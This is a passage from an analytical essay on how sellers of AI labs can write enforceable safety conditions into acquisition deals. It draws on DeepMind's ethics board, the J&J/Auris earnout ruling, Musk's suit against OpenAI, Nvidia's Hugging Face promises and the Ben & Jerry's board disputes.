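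Nobody has published the agreement, and that one unnamed person's account is the only evidence of its reported effect. The source may well have seen the document, but "solid" is an opinion about how the contract would hold up in a dispute that had never happened. Employing senior barristers shows that the parties took the drafting seriously, but not that the agreement would survive in court. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about it and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority from the start.

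There is much better evidence that a board of some kind existed. The Guardian reported that Hassabis told a press conference in January 2016 that "we have convened our ethics board" and called it an internal board. Seven years later, when TIME asked whether the independent board rumoured to be part of the sale existed, he said he could neither confirm nor deny it because it was "all confidential". The claim that the board had legal control over AGI still depends on Hodson's source.

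Even if that source was right, the agreement's effectiveness would depend on several things, including who decides when AGI has arrived. A lab's abilities grow gradually, and if Google could decide that a system fell short of AGI, the board's control might never begin. Google would have risked losing control over systems it was already selling if the decision belonged to the board.

It is also unclear who had a majority on the board. A second unnamed source, close to both companies, told Hodson that all three DeepMind founders were members, but the number of other members is unknown. If the founders could outvote the rest, the agreement kept AGI under the control of the people who built it rather than under independent oversight. The founders also worked for Google after the sale. Unless the agreement let them keep their seats after leaving the company, Google could change the board's membership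 by firing them, and the board would have little real independence.

Hodson describes the agreement as a contract between the two companies, separate from anyone's rights as a shareholder, so it could have outlasted the sale. But Google now owned DeepMind, and DeepMind could hold Google to the agreement only if its own leaders were free to do so.

Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, told The Guardian he could not think of another small group that had set up such a mechanism while selling itself to a large company. The parties therefore had no tested model to copy, which may explain some of the vagueness.

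### Who obtained the terms

Nearly all the evidence suggests that DeepMind's founders asked for the safety conditions. Eustace remembers Hassabis raising the subject himself, and his recollection is especially useful because he was on Google's side of the negotiation. Mustafa Suleyman pushed hardest of DeepMind's leaders for an ethics and safety board, according to the *Book review*. Hassabis and Suleyman both have an interest in presenting the sale as a principled decision, and Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length for his book. But the early press reports, which appeared before anyone had a reputation to defend, also say that the demand came from DeepMind.

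The evidence that investors secured the ethics board is thin and rests mainly on Tallinn. He told The Guardian that handing powerful AI to the highest bidder was unlikely to lead to "the best world we can imagine", and he called ethics boards a partial solution. He was a DeepMind director who approved of the idea and may well have encouraged it, but his comments don't establish that he proposed the board, drafted its powers or made Google agree to it. He also said he did not know the details of the negotiations.

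The investors had more effect on whether DeepMind sold than on the terms of the sale. Thiel's decision to stop investing made it harder for DeepMind to stay independent, and Musk may have brought the company to Page's attention. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind himself to change who would control the technology, but he failed. None of this led Google to accept a safety condition, so the case is weak evidence that minority investors can impose such conditions on a buyer.

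### Timing, rival bids and investors who want to be paid

Before signing, DeepMind's founders could choose Facebook, stay independent for a while or refuse to work for Google. Signing removed the first two options and made the third expensive. Hodson reports that in 2019 the founders were only just nearing the date when they could leave with their full compensation from the sale. He estimates that Hassabis's stock was worth around £100 million. One source told Hodson that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had delayed that date by two years. The founders still had influence because their staff were loyal to them, but using it now meant risking their own money.

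Sellers should therefore settle safety terms early, preferably before they promise to negotiate with only one buyer. Buyers often ask for this promise once the two sides have agreed an outline of the deal. Once sellers have made it, they can't turn to a rival bidder, and they depend on the buyer's goodwill to add anything the outline left out. The outline should state who appoints the review body and whether that body can block a decision, because accounts of DeepMind's board differ on these points. Sellers can also ask the buyer to announce the terms. The public learned of DeepMind's ethics board from a leak, and the secrecy has made it hard for outsiders to tell whether Google kept its word.

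A rival bid lets sellers trade some of the sale price for safety promises. Suppose Facebook had offered $550 million with no safety terms and Google $500 million. Google could have closed the gap by adding $50 million in cash or by making promises the founders valued at least as highly. It would have preferred the promises if it expected them to cost less than $50 million. A lower bidder can win this way, but the buyer that takes the promises least seriously can offer them most freely, so the founders have to judge which buyer intends to keep them.

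In this example the founders, with about 31% of the shares, would have given up around $15 million by choosing Google, and the other shareholders about $35 million. A bidder can also reward founders separately through salaries and bonuses, so the actual split might differ. But founders who take a lower bid for the sake of safety give up other people's money as well as their own, and they need their investors to accept the loss.

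A small shareholder's vote, such as Tallinn's 1% or Musk's 3%, has much less influence on the terms of a sale than a second bidder. Such an investor could do more by introducing another buyer or offering the lab enough money to operate for another year. Either would make the founders' threat to walk away more believable. The investor would still have to persuade the founders to use that threat to win safety terms rather than a higher price.

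Most investors have good reason not to hold out for stronger safety conditions. A 5,000% return, the figure reported for DeepMind's early backers, turns £1 million into £51 million. Suppose the shares would be worth half as much if the sale collapsed. An investor who creates a 10% risk of collapse by insisting on a stronger review body gives up about £2.5 million in expected value, more than twice the original investment. The investor bears that loss alone, while most of the benefit of safer AI goes to other people. Someone like Tallinn might accept the trade, but a venture fund would find it much harder to justify because it has its own backers to repay. A safety-minded investor has a better chance of winning the others' support before any buyer has named a price.

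## Writing a condition that can be enforced after closing

A buyer and seller who agree on the aim of a safety condition still have to word it so that a judge could apply it years later, after the negotiators have left. A clause such as "an independent board will review safety" is easy for both sides to sign because it commits the buyer to very little. A better clause specifies what the buyer promises, which technology the promise covers, what triggers it, how long it lasts, whether it binds later owners, who may sue and what a court can order.

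No court seems to have ruled on a safety condition from the sale of an AI lab. The closest evidence comes from a dispute about surgical robots.

### A promise that cost Johnson & Johnson $811 million

In February 2019, the healthcare company Johnson & Johnson (J&J) agreed to buy Auris Health, which was developing surgical robots. J&J would pay $3.4 billion at closing and up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached ten milestones by set dates. Lawyers call this kind of later payment an earnout. Auris's leaders had been reluctant to sell because they feared losing their autonomy inside a large company, and because J&J already had a competing robot called Verb. The founders of an AI lab might have similar worries about a buyer with its own research group.

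J&J promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the eight milestones that depended on regulators. The phrase is vague, but the contract defined it as the effort J&J usually made for its own "priority medical device products" at a similar stage, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026). Both sides understood that only one J&J product, an orthopaedic robot called Velys, qualified, so a court could compare J&J's efforts on the milestones with its efforts on Velys. J&J also promised not to act with the intent to avoid the payments.

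Within days of closing, J&J set Auris's main robot, iPlatform, against Verb in an internal contest. More than 80 Auris staff left their planned work to prepare a prototype for the contest. iPlatform won, but J&J then merged the two projects, even though it had forecast that this would cause a year's delay. It also dropped Auris's plan to seek clearance for simple operations first. In 2020 it wrote the value of the milestone payments down to zero, recording a gain of about $984 million, and stopped rewarding staff for reaching the contract's milestones. By the end of 2021 it had shelved iPlatform, and it never paid any of the $2.35 billion.

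Fortis Advisors, a firm acting for Auris's former shareholders, sued in October 2020. The Court of Chancery ruled in 2024 that J&J had broken its promise. To calculate the damages, the court multiplied each missed payment by the chance of success that the parties had expected at the time of the merger. One payment of $400 million had a 75% chance, and five payments of $150 million each had an 80% chance, so the damages were $300 million plus $600 million. The court added about $61 million for fraud, because J&J's chief executive had called a different milestone almost certain without disclosing that a patient had died in a related study. With interest, the judgment exceeded $1 billion.

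In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of this but removed the $300 million for the first milestone. The contract tied that milestone to a 510(k) clearance, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives to devices that closely resemble one already on the market. After closing, the FDA decided that robots like iPlatform needed a different procedure, De Novo review. The lower court had treated the two as equivalent under the implied covenant of good faith, a term that Delaware law reads into every contract. The Supreme Court held that this covenant fills a gap only when the parties could not have anticipated what happened, and Auris could have asked for wording that covered other procedures. The court upheld the award for the later milestones because iPlatform, once approved under De Novo review, could itself have served as the similar device for further 510(k) clearances.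 Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Fortis, puts the final judgment at about $811 million.

The case is strong evidence that a court will enforce a buyer's promise about how it will run the business it has bought, even when the promise restricts its commercial choices. But J&J's breach cost the shareholders money, and the court could calculate how much from figures in the contract. Most safety conditions have no payment attached. The lawsuit also took more than five years, and it got the shareholders compensation but did not get the robot finished.

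### What the promise covers

A court can enforce a promise much more easily if it describes an act that someone can check. J&J had also assured Auris that it would provide vast resources and integrate the company with a "light touch". The trial court considered these statements puffery, too aspirational to support a fraud claim. A court would probably also dismiss a buyer's assurance that it takes safety extremely seriously, but not a promise to give outside testers access to a model 60 days before release.

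If the parties can't list every act in advance, they can base the standard on the buyer's own conduct, as Auris did. A buyer might promise to test the lab's models at least as thoroughly as its own most capable ones. This standard rises if the buyer improves its testing but falls if the buyer cuts testing everywhere, so the seller also needs a fixed minimum.

The buyer will usually ask for some discretion. J&J's contract let it consider ten factors, including profitability and competition. *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* (Holmes, Halper and colleagues, 2026) explains that the court refused to let these factors override the duty to treat iPlatform as a priority. Sellers can avoid that argument by stating in the contract that commercial pressure never excuses a missed safety review.

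The definition of the technology needs particular care because AI changes quickly. In the J&J ruling, the court relied on an earlier case in which a partner in a mobile phone business had promised not to compete in "Cellular Service". The contract defined that term by the licences the US telecoms regulator issued at the time. The regulator later created a new class of licence for a newer service, and the court refused to extend the promise to that service. A safety condition that covers only "large language models" could become obsolete in the same way.

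A condition can also fail because nobody can tell whether a system counts as the lab's technology. A promise about "DeepMind's technology", for example, would be hard to apply to models that Google built after merging DeepMind with Google Brain. The condition could cover any model that the lab's research staff helped build or that uses the lab's code or trained models. If it applies only above some level of ability, the parties also need a way to measure ability. The computing power used in training is fairly easy to check, but more efficient methods could let a dangerous system fall below the threshold. Test results track danger more closely, though a buyer that runs the tests can influence them.

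The trigger should be an event that the buyer can't easily avoid. The drug company Glaxo owed royalties until the last valid claim in certain patents expired, but the contract did not count claims that Glaxo had disclaimed. Glaxo disclaimed a key patent to end the royalties, and the Delaware Supreme Court held that the contract allowed this. If the trigger is building AGI, a buyer that decides for itself whether its lab has done so can avoid it in a similar way. Delaware courts expect a party with discretion over a central part of a contract to use it in good faith, but the seller would have to prove bad faith on a question that divides experts. A product release, a contract with an army or the end of a training run would be a safer trigger.

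Duration matters more for safety conditions than for most promises in a sale. Auris's last milestone expired less than six years after closing, while a promise about AGI might have to last for decades. If a contract has no stated end, a court may let either side end it on reasonable notice. The right to sue also expires. Delaware normally allows three years from the breach, although parties to a written contract worth at least $100,000 can agree on up to 20. England allows six years, or twelve if the parties sign the contract as a deed. Former owners may not hear about a secret breach for years, so they have good reason to ask for a longer period.

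A contract binds the company that signed it, and the buyer may later move the lab's models to a different subsidiary or sell them. The condition should therefore cover every company in the buyer's group and forbid any transfer unless the recipient signs the same promise.

### Who may sue, and for what loss

Normally, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. In a typical UK sale, the shareholders sign the purchase agreement and can sue to enforce it. In a US merger, the lab signs and most shareholders do not. If the lab is the only party on the seller's side, as in DeepMind's reported agreement with Google, the buyer controls the only party that could sue it after closing.

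Even former shareholders who have standing may be unable to prove a loss. Suppose an investor receives $80 million in cash, and the buyer abolishes the promised review body a year later. The investor still has its $80 million, and the public bears the added risk. Contract damages normally compensate only the claimant's own loss, so the investor could win the case and receive a nominal $1.

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 gives an outsider standing to enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term is meant to benefit that outsider and the contract doesn't show a contrary intention. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description, but the outsider need not exist yet. Founders could therefore give the right to a charity they plan to set up after the sale.

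Such a charity could seek the same remedies as someone who had signed the contract. Once it has told the buyer that it accepts the right, the buyer and sellers can't normally remove that right without the charity's consent, unless the contract lets them. But many commercial contracts exclude the Act in a standard clause near the end, so a seller has to notice that clause and delete it. Even under the Act, a charity that lost no money would struggle to claim ordinary damages.

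In US deals, one firm commonly serves as shareholder representative and brings claims for all the former shareholders, as Fortis did for Auris's. The shareholders can then share the cost, and the buyer faces one opponent. Since 2024, Delaware's corporation law has expressly allowed a merger agreement to give the representative sole authority to enforce the shareholders' rights. This arrangement suits earnouts, where everyone wants the same money, better than it suits safety conditions. The representative could drop a safety claim in return for cash, and a worried investor with 3% of the shares might have no right to continue alone. The sellers could appoint a separate representative for the safety terms, with its own budget, or give an independent board or public authority the right to enforce them.

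### Musk's claim against OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce commitments that OpenAI's founders made before anyone had shares to sell. He donated about $38 million to the non-profit between 2016 and 2020. According to the January 2026 court order in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*, the founders had agreed that "safety should be a first-class requirement" and that OpenAI would not exist for anyone's private gain. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that Musk says he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a non-profit. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and later moved nearly all its intellectual property there.

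Musk sued in August 2024. He mainly claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust, in which OpenAI held the money for a particular public purpose, and that its leaders had breached that trust. He also alleged fraud and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of helping. He wanted the for-profit company dismantled and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman removed. OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay OpenAI's non-profit foundation up to $150 billion, according to Michigan Public (2026).

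Musk's right to sue was uncertain because California once let only its attorney general enforce a charitable trust. In 1964 the state's Supreme Court extended that right to people with a special interest in the trust, such as trustees. In 2005 an appeal court let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles over a professorship in heart and chest surgery. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers followed these decisions and held that Musk could bring his claim as a donor, even though he had given the money through intermediaries.

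Whether a trust existed at all was a harder question, and the judge called it "a toss-up" when she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that a donor can't control a non-profit's choice to convert "without a binding legal contract". OpenAI's lawyer argued at the trial that Musk had given his money without conditions.

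The trial didn't settle the question. Fortune (2026) reported that on 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury decided after about two hours that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The judge adopted its finding. Musk had argued that the breach was not complete, or that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the limits on investors' profits. OpenAI pointed instead to the end of his direct donations in 2017 and the creation of the for-profit company in 2019, according to the Daily Journal.

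There was considerable evidence that Musk knew enough to sue earlier. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement the following March, and Musk replied to neither. In September 2020 he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". But the court order records no evidence that Altman told him how high the profit limits were or told him that nearly all the non-profit's assets had moved.

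Other parts of the case, mainly about competition law, are continuing, and the judge has appointed a mediator. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, by about October 2026 she had not entered a separate final judgment on the trust claims, and Musk had not appealed. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still mentioned only his statement that he would appeal.

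A signed agreement that listed the commitments and gave Musk the right to enforce them would have avoided most of the argument over standing and the existence of a trust. He would still have had to sue before the deadline. An investor who keeps quiet to stay on good terms with a lab may lose the right to sue, so the agreement should also require the lab to give formal notice of any change to its commitments.

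### What a court can order

Damages are the usual remedy for a broken contract, and the parties don't need to arrange them in advance. The J&J case shows that they can be large enough to matter even to a very rich buyer. But they work badly for safety conditions, because the claimant has usually lost little or nothing and the award comes after the harm.

The contract can instead name a sum for each breach, for example $50 million whenever the buyer releases a model without the promised review. The claimant then doesn't have to prove its loss. But courts won't enforce a sum that is really a punishment. In England, the Supreme Court held in *Cavendish v. Makdessi* (2015) that the sum must not be out of all proportion to the claimant's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. That interest can go beyond compensation, which helps a seller concerned about safety. Delaware courts ask whether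 the loss was hard to estimate and whether the sum was a reasonable forecast of it. A former shareholder who expects no financial loss may have trouble showing that the forecast was reasonable. A wealthy buyer might also treat the sum as the price of ignoring the condition.

Setting money aside at closing avoids the problem of collecting payment later. In most sales, a neutral party holds some of the sellers' money to protect the buyer against undisclosed debts. Using the same arrangement for safety would punish the sellers for the buyer's breach, so the buyer has to put up the money instead. It might deposit $50 million and get back $5 million after each year without a breach. The deposit would give the buyer a reason to comply from the first day, but after nine years only $5 million would remain, perhaps just as the technology became most dangerous. If the money goes to the former shareholders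 after a breach, they have a reason to allege one.

An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, suits safety conditions best because it can prevent the harm. Courts are more willing to stop a specific act than to make a company run a process for years. In 1997 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, refused to make a supermarket chain keep a loss-making shop open until its lease ended, partly because judges might have had to supervise the business repeatedly. A duty to maintain a review board raises the same difficulty, but a ban on releasing a model until the board has approved it is much easier to enforce. The claimant has to learn of a planned release in time to stop it, because no order can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

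The most drastic remedy is to take the technology away from the buyer. The UCLA donor used a version of this. Its gift would pass to another medical school if UCLA failed to meet the conditions, which gave that school a reason to watch UCLA. A lab's owners could keep its technology in a separate company and license it to the buyer on terms that end the licence after a serious breach. But the buyer's engineers would still know how the systems work, and the buyer's products might depend on those systems. The new holder would also need enough staff, computing power and security to look after the technology, or the transfer could make it less safe.

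### Rewriting the clause

The clause "an independent board will review safety" becomes much longer once it answers these questions. The figures below are only examples.

| Original wording | Enforceable wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "An independent board" | A board of five people, of whom the buyer appoints two. No member may work for the buyer or own its shares. | A court can check these facts more easily than it can judge independence. |
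| "will review" | The buyer will not release a covered system, or use it outside testing, until the board approves it in writing. | A ban on a specific act is easier to enforce than a duty to run a process. |
| "safety" | The board may refuse approval if the system fails a test in Schedule 1 or the buyer has not completed the tests. It may replace an outdated test with an equivalent one. | The board has a standard to apply, and the clause survives changes in testing. |
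| Nothing on technology | A covered system is any AI system above the ability level in Schedule 1 that uses the lab's code, trained models or research staff, whatever its technical design. | The buyer can't escape by changing the method or renaming the lab. |
| Nothing on a trigger | The buyer will send the board all test results within 30 days of finishing training. The board will decide within 60 days of receiving them. | The buyer can't withhold results indefinitely, and the board can't delay indefinitely. |
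| Nothing on duration | The clause lasts for 20 years from closing, even if the buyer merges or closes the lab. | Reorganising the business doesn't end the promise. |
| Nothing on later owners | The clause binds every company in the buyer's group. The buyer will not transfer a covered system unless the recipient signs the same terms. | The promise follows the technology. |
| Nothing on who may sue | The charity in Schedule 2 may enforce this clause as if it had signed the agreement. Nobody may change the clause without its consent. | Someone outside the buyer's control has standing. |
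| Nothing on remedies | The charity may seek an injunction. The buyer will also pay the charity $50 million for each release without approval. | The charity need not prove a financial loss to claim the agreed sum. |

The buyer will probably object most to the board's veto, since it could stop a product worth billions. A compromise would let the board delay a release for 60 days and publish its objections, after which the buyer could go ahead. That would protect the public less, but a buyer is more likely to accept it, and a court could still enforce the delay.

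The precise wording also gives the buyer's lawyers more terms to exploit. For example, they might argue that a limited trial with 10,000 customers is "testing". A definition of testing would answer that argument, and a short statement of the clause's purpose could help a court decide arguments that nobody foresaw.

### Nvidia's promises about Hugging Face

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train advanced AI, announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, for $12.93 billion (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). Nvidia's public promises are mostly about openness and competition, not safety, but the same drafting questions apply to them.

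In its announcement, Nvidia promised that Hugging Face "will remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem". It also promised that developers would not have to use Nvidia's chips to build on the site or deploy models through it, and that Hugging Face would continue to support open models from every developer, as well as competing chips and cloud services.

The promise about chips is the clearest. If Hugging Face refused to deploy a model unless the developer used Nvidia hardware, anyone could see the breach. But Nvidia could keep this promise and still make its own chips the default or the cheapest option. The promise of an "open platform" is much harder to test, because it could allow new fees or stricter rules about which models the site accepts. In a fraud case like the one against J&J, a court might well treat the phrase as puffery.

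The promises cover Hugging Face but may not cover a new service that Nvidia might build from Hugging Face's technology. No event has to trigger them because they describe how the site will operate all the time. "Will remain" and "will continue" set no end date, so Nvidia could argue that it kept its word by leaving the site unchanged for a few years. The announcement also doesn't bind a later owner of Hugging Face.

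The public statement also names no remedy and gives nobody a right to sue. Hugging Face's 18 million users are not parties to the sale, and a company's public statement about its plans does not normally create a contract with everyone who reads it. Former shareholders might have standing if the merger agreement contains the same promises, but those paid in cash would have trouble showing a loss. A regulator might be able to act if the statement was misleading.

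Nvidia has commercial reasons to keep Hugging Face open, since widely used open models increase demand for chips. Those reasons could weaken if rival chips became popular on the site. Nvidia could give developers firmer protection by signing a fixed-term contract with a foundation that represents them. The contract would give the foundation a right to an injunction if the site started to favour Nvidia's hardware.

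## Choosing who holds the condition after closing

Even a well-drafted safety condition needs someone willing and able to enforce it. The sellers have been paid and may have lost interest, so the job usually goes to someone else, such as an independent board inside the lab, a foundation or trust with voting power over the lab, or a public authority.

When choosing a holder, it helps to ask whether the owner can remove it, whether it will find out what the lab is doing in time to act, whether it can afford to sue a company worth billions, and whether its own interests distort its judgement.

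| Holder | Removal by the owner | Information | Money to sue | Its own interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent board in a subsidiary | Possible indirectly, through rules on who may serve | Good while the owner cooperates | Usually comes from the owner | Directors may favour their own causes |
| Controlling foundation | Difficult while it keeps its special votes | Good if it has its own experts | Plentiful if it owns shares in the lab | It gets richer as the lab grows |
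| Trust that elects directors | Possible if enough shareholders agree | Depends on its right to notice | Less important, because it can vote | Weak if trustees own no shares |
| Competition authority | Impossible | Strong legal powers | Public funds | Its task is to protect competition |

### What Ben & Jerry's board received in 2000

The best documented independent board inside a subsidiary belongs to Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker known for its political campaigns. The consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000 through a US subsidiary, Conopco. Co-founder Ben Cohen filed the merger agreement in court with his *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022), so outsiders can read its terms, unlike DeepMind's.

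The agreement created a board of 11, with seven independent directors, two directors from an outside company called Meadowbrook Lane, one from Unilever, and the chief executive. Each year the independent directors choose the candidates for their own seats, and Unilever, as the only shareholder, must elect them. Unilever may remove an independent director only when a majority of the independent directors ask it to in writing.

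The board has "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. If a majority reasonably decides a step is inconsistent with the brand's essential character, the board can stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark.

Unilever kept control of finance, operations and everything else the agreement did not give to the board. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive after consulting a small committee of directors, and it decides the annual business plan if the two sides can't agree. The directors must also follow Unilever's code of business conduct, which became important 25 years later.

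The agreement limits much more tightly who can go to court. Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it violated the agreement. The contract Cohen filed gives that right to two named people, Henry Morgan and Jeff Furman, but only for a few clauses.

| Promise | Who may enforce it besides the companies that signed |
|---|---|
| No removal of independent directors without their colleagues' request | Anyone who was a director just before the breach |
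| Election of the candidates the independent directors choose | The same people, or a candidate Unilever refused to appoint |
| A living wage, operations in Vermont for five years, and no large job cuts for two | Morgan and Furman together |
| A $5 million fund for businesses with a social purpose | Morgan and Furman together |
| A one-off gift of at least $5 million to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity | The charity |
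| Yearly charitable contributions | Nobody |
| The board's authority over the social mission and the brand | Nobody |

Ben & Jerry's itself signed the agreement, so it can sue over the board's authority. But Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's, much as Google owned DeepMind.

### The lawsuits of 2022 and 2024

In May 2021, Ben & Jerry's board decided that selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank was inconsistent with the brand, according to the company's *Complaint in Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc* (2022). Unilever publicly acknowledged the board's right to decide on the social mission. But in June 2022 it sold the brand's trademark rights in Israel and the Palestinian territories to a distributor who would continue sales there. The board had neither agreed to this nor been consulted, according to a later court filing in *Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc v Unilever PLC et al* (2025).

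The board voted 5–2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees voting against (Van Voris, 2022). Unilever replied that it had the right to make the deal and that the deal had already closed. In August, Judge Andrew Carter refused to block the deal. He found the alleged harm too speculative because the products would carry new Hebrew and Arabic trademarks and customers were unlikely to confuse them with other Ben & Jerry's ice cream.

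The merger agreement states that any breach would cause irreparable damage, the kind of harm that normally justifies an injunction. The judge still wanted evidence of harm. An AI lab's board could have the same trouble stopping its owner from licensing a model to a risky customer, because it might need evidence of harm before any accident had happened. The parties could reduce the problem by making the board's written approval a condition of any licence, although a judge would still have some discretion to refuse an injunction.

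Unilever and the board settled the case later in 2022. According to the directors, the settlement required Unilever to pay Ben & Jerry's $2.5 million and to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years to benefit Palestinian almond farmers.

Less than two years later, in November 2024, the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had stopped the brand four times from calling for a ceasefire in Gaza. It also alleged that Unilever had threatened to dismantle the board and sue individual directors (Fortune, 2024). Later versions of the complaint added that Unilever had suppressed criticism of President Trump and forced out a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denied censoring the brand and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily. In any case, the merger agreement gives Unilever the final decision on who holds that job, provided that it consults the directors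 in good faith.

### How the independent directors lost their seats

In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream business as a new listed company, Magnum, and kept a stake of just under 20%. That month Ben & Jerry's introduced a nine-year limit on directors' service. The limit counted years already served, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Just Food reported that the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors, Daryn Dodson and Jennifer Henderson, could not stand again as a result.

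By January 2026 Ben & Jerry's board had shrunk from eight members to two, the chief executive and a Unilever appointee. Magnum said the other departures happened because the remaining independent directors had not agreed to take compliance training, according to HNGN's *Ben & Jerry's Board Reduced to Two Directors After Magnum's Misconduct Allegations* (2026).

Magnum argues that it was repairing a badly run board. It accused Mittal of serious misconduct and cited concerns about conflicts of interest from an Ernst & Young audit of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation. In counterclaims filed on 4 September 2026, it alleged that she had abused colleagues, put friends on the board and steered about $350,000 of the foundation's money to the Oakland Institute, a non-profit she founded (News India Times, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture*). Magnum says that its governance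 changes follow the merger agreement and that it wants a board with an independent majority.

Mittal's lawyer called the allegations character assassination prompted by her support for Palestinian rights. Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation and says they have concealed the audit report. *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (Ben & Jerry's Foundation, 2026) presents several of the complaints as objections to a chair doing her job. For example, Magnum had called it a waste of resources when she opposed ingredient changes that she feared would lower the products' quality. Without the audit report, outsiders can't tell how serious the alleged conflicts were.

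The legal question is what the merger agreement allows, not whether Mittal was a good chair. The agreement contains no term limit, and it requires the owner to elect the candidates that the independent directors choose. Applying a limit retroactively comes close to removing directors without a request from their colleagues. Magnum has a better argument about the training, because the agreement binds every director to Unilever's code of conduct, though it is less clear that this covers new rules Magnum wrote.

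The agreement also leaves a gap after the merger. Independent directors fill vacancies among themselves, but no rule covers what happens if none are left. The drafters covered that case only for the short period before the merger took effect, when the other directors could choose three outsiders.

### Who could sue for Ben & Jerry's

On 21 August 2026 Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims, and part of an eighth, in the second lawsuit. He ruled that the independent directors and the charity had no right to sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). He acknowledged a tension between the board's authority and the limits on its power to sue, but found that the board's powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively" and did not include the right to sue for the company.

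The directors may continue to challenge the new eligibility rules. They may also sue on their own behalf over the payments due under the 2022 settlement, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) explains. The judge did not decide whether Unilever had censored the brand. The censorship claims failed because the wrong people had brought them, and Magnum, now the main defendant, controls the company that could bring them properly. In a statement quoted by Just Food, Magnum points out that the judge hasn't ruled on the merits of the surviving claims either.

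Five days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors, Nora Benavidez, Michael McAfee and Eva Schulte. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that they have backgrounds in areas such as civil rights, economic equity and free speech. Cohen argued that the company had added them improperly. A company spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement, according to *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). The new directors know that their predecessors lost their seats under the owner's rules, though they may still act independently.

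By October 2026 the board had five members. Cohen and his co-founder, Jerry Greenfield, were exploring a plan to make the company employee-owned, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*. The plan needs Magnum's approval, and Magnum says the brand is not for sale.

### What an AI lab can copy and what it should change

Suppose the buyer of an AI lab agrees to an independent safety board that can block a model's release. Three years later, the board blocks an important product. The buyer then adopts a conflict-of-interest policy that bars anyone who has worked for an AI safety charity from serving as a director. Half the board has to leave, although the buyer has dismissed no one and the policy might sound reasonable.

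The sale agreement can prevent this by fixing the eligibility rules at closing and requiring the board's consent to any change. It also needs a fair way to remove directors who misbehave, because a board that chooses its own successors can protect bad members as well as good ones. A neutral arbitrator could decide whether the buyer has proved misconduct. If several seats become vacant at once, an outside organisation named in the agreement could fill them.

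Every power the board receives should come with a right to enforce it in the board's own name. Ben & Jerry's directors had authority over the social mission for 26 years before a judge ruled that they could not sue on the company's behalf to defend it. The ruling applied New York law and depended on the wording of one contract, so a court elsewhere might allow such a suit under a different agreement. Sellers can avoid relying on that possibility by adding a sentence to the agreement that gives the board the right to sue.

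The board also needs money that the owner can't cut off. The merger agreement required Ben & Jerry's to support its charity for at least ten years. After that, the payments could stop if Unilever reasonably objected to the charity's work. ARY News' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* reports that the charity says Magnum stopped its funding. In VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*, Magnum said it would continue to fund "a grant-giving foundation", which could be a different one. Ben & Jerry's has since announced that it intends to replace the charity. A buyer could instead pay $20 million at closing into a legal fund that can be spent only on enforcing the safety terms.

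An AI lab's board will probably find it harder to get information than an ice cream company's board. Anyone can see where ice cream is sold and whether the company has published a statement on Gaza, but a safety board may learn of a dangerous test result only if the lab's staff report it. The Ben & Jerry's agreement provided for an outside adviser to publish an annual audit of Unilever's social performance, but it gave neither the board nor the adviser a personal right to enforce that clause.

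A large technology company that buys an AI lab also has less commercial reason to keep its promises. Customers buy Ben & Jerry's partly because of its politics, so an owner that silences the brand risks losing sales. Most customers of a large technology company would never notice if it abolished a subsidiary's safety board. A larger board, such as the nine-person one once proposed for DeepMind, would face these problems as well.

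### OpenAI's controlling foundation

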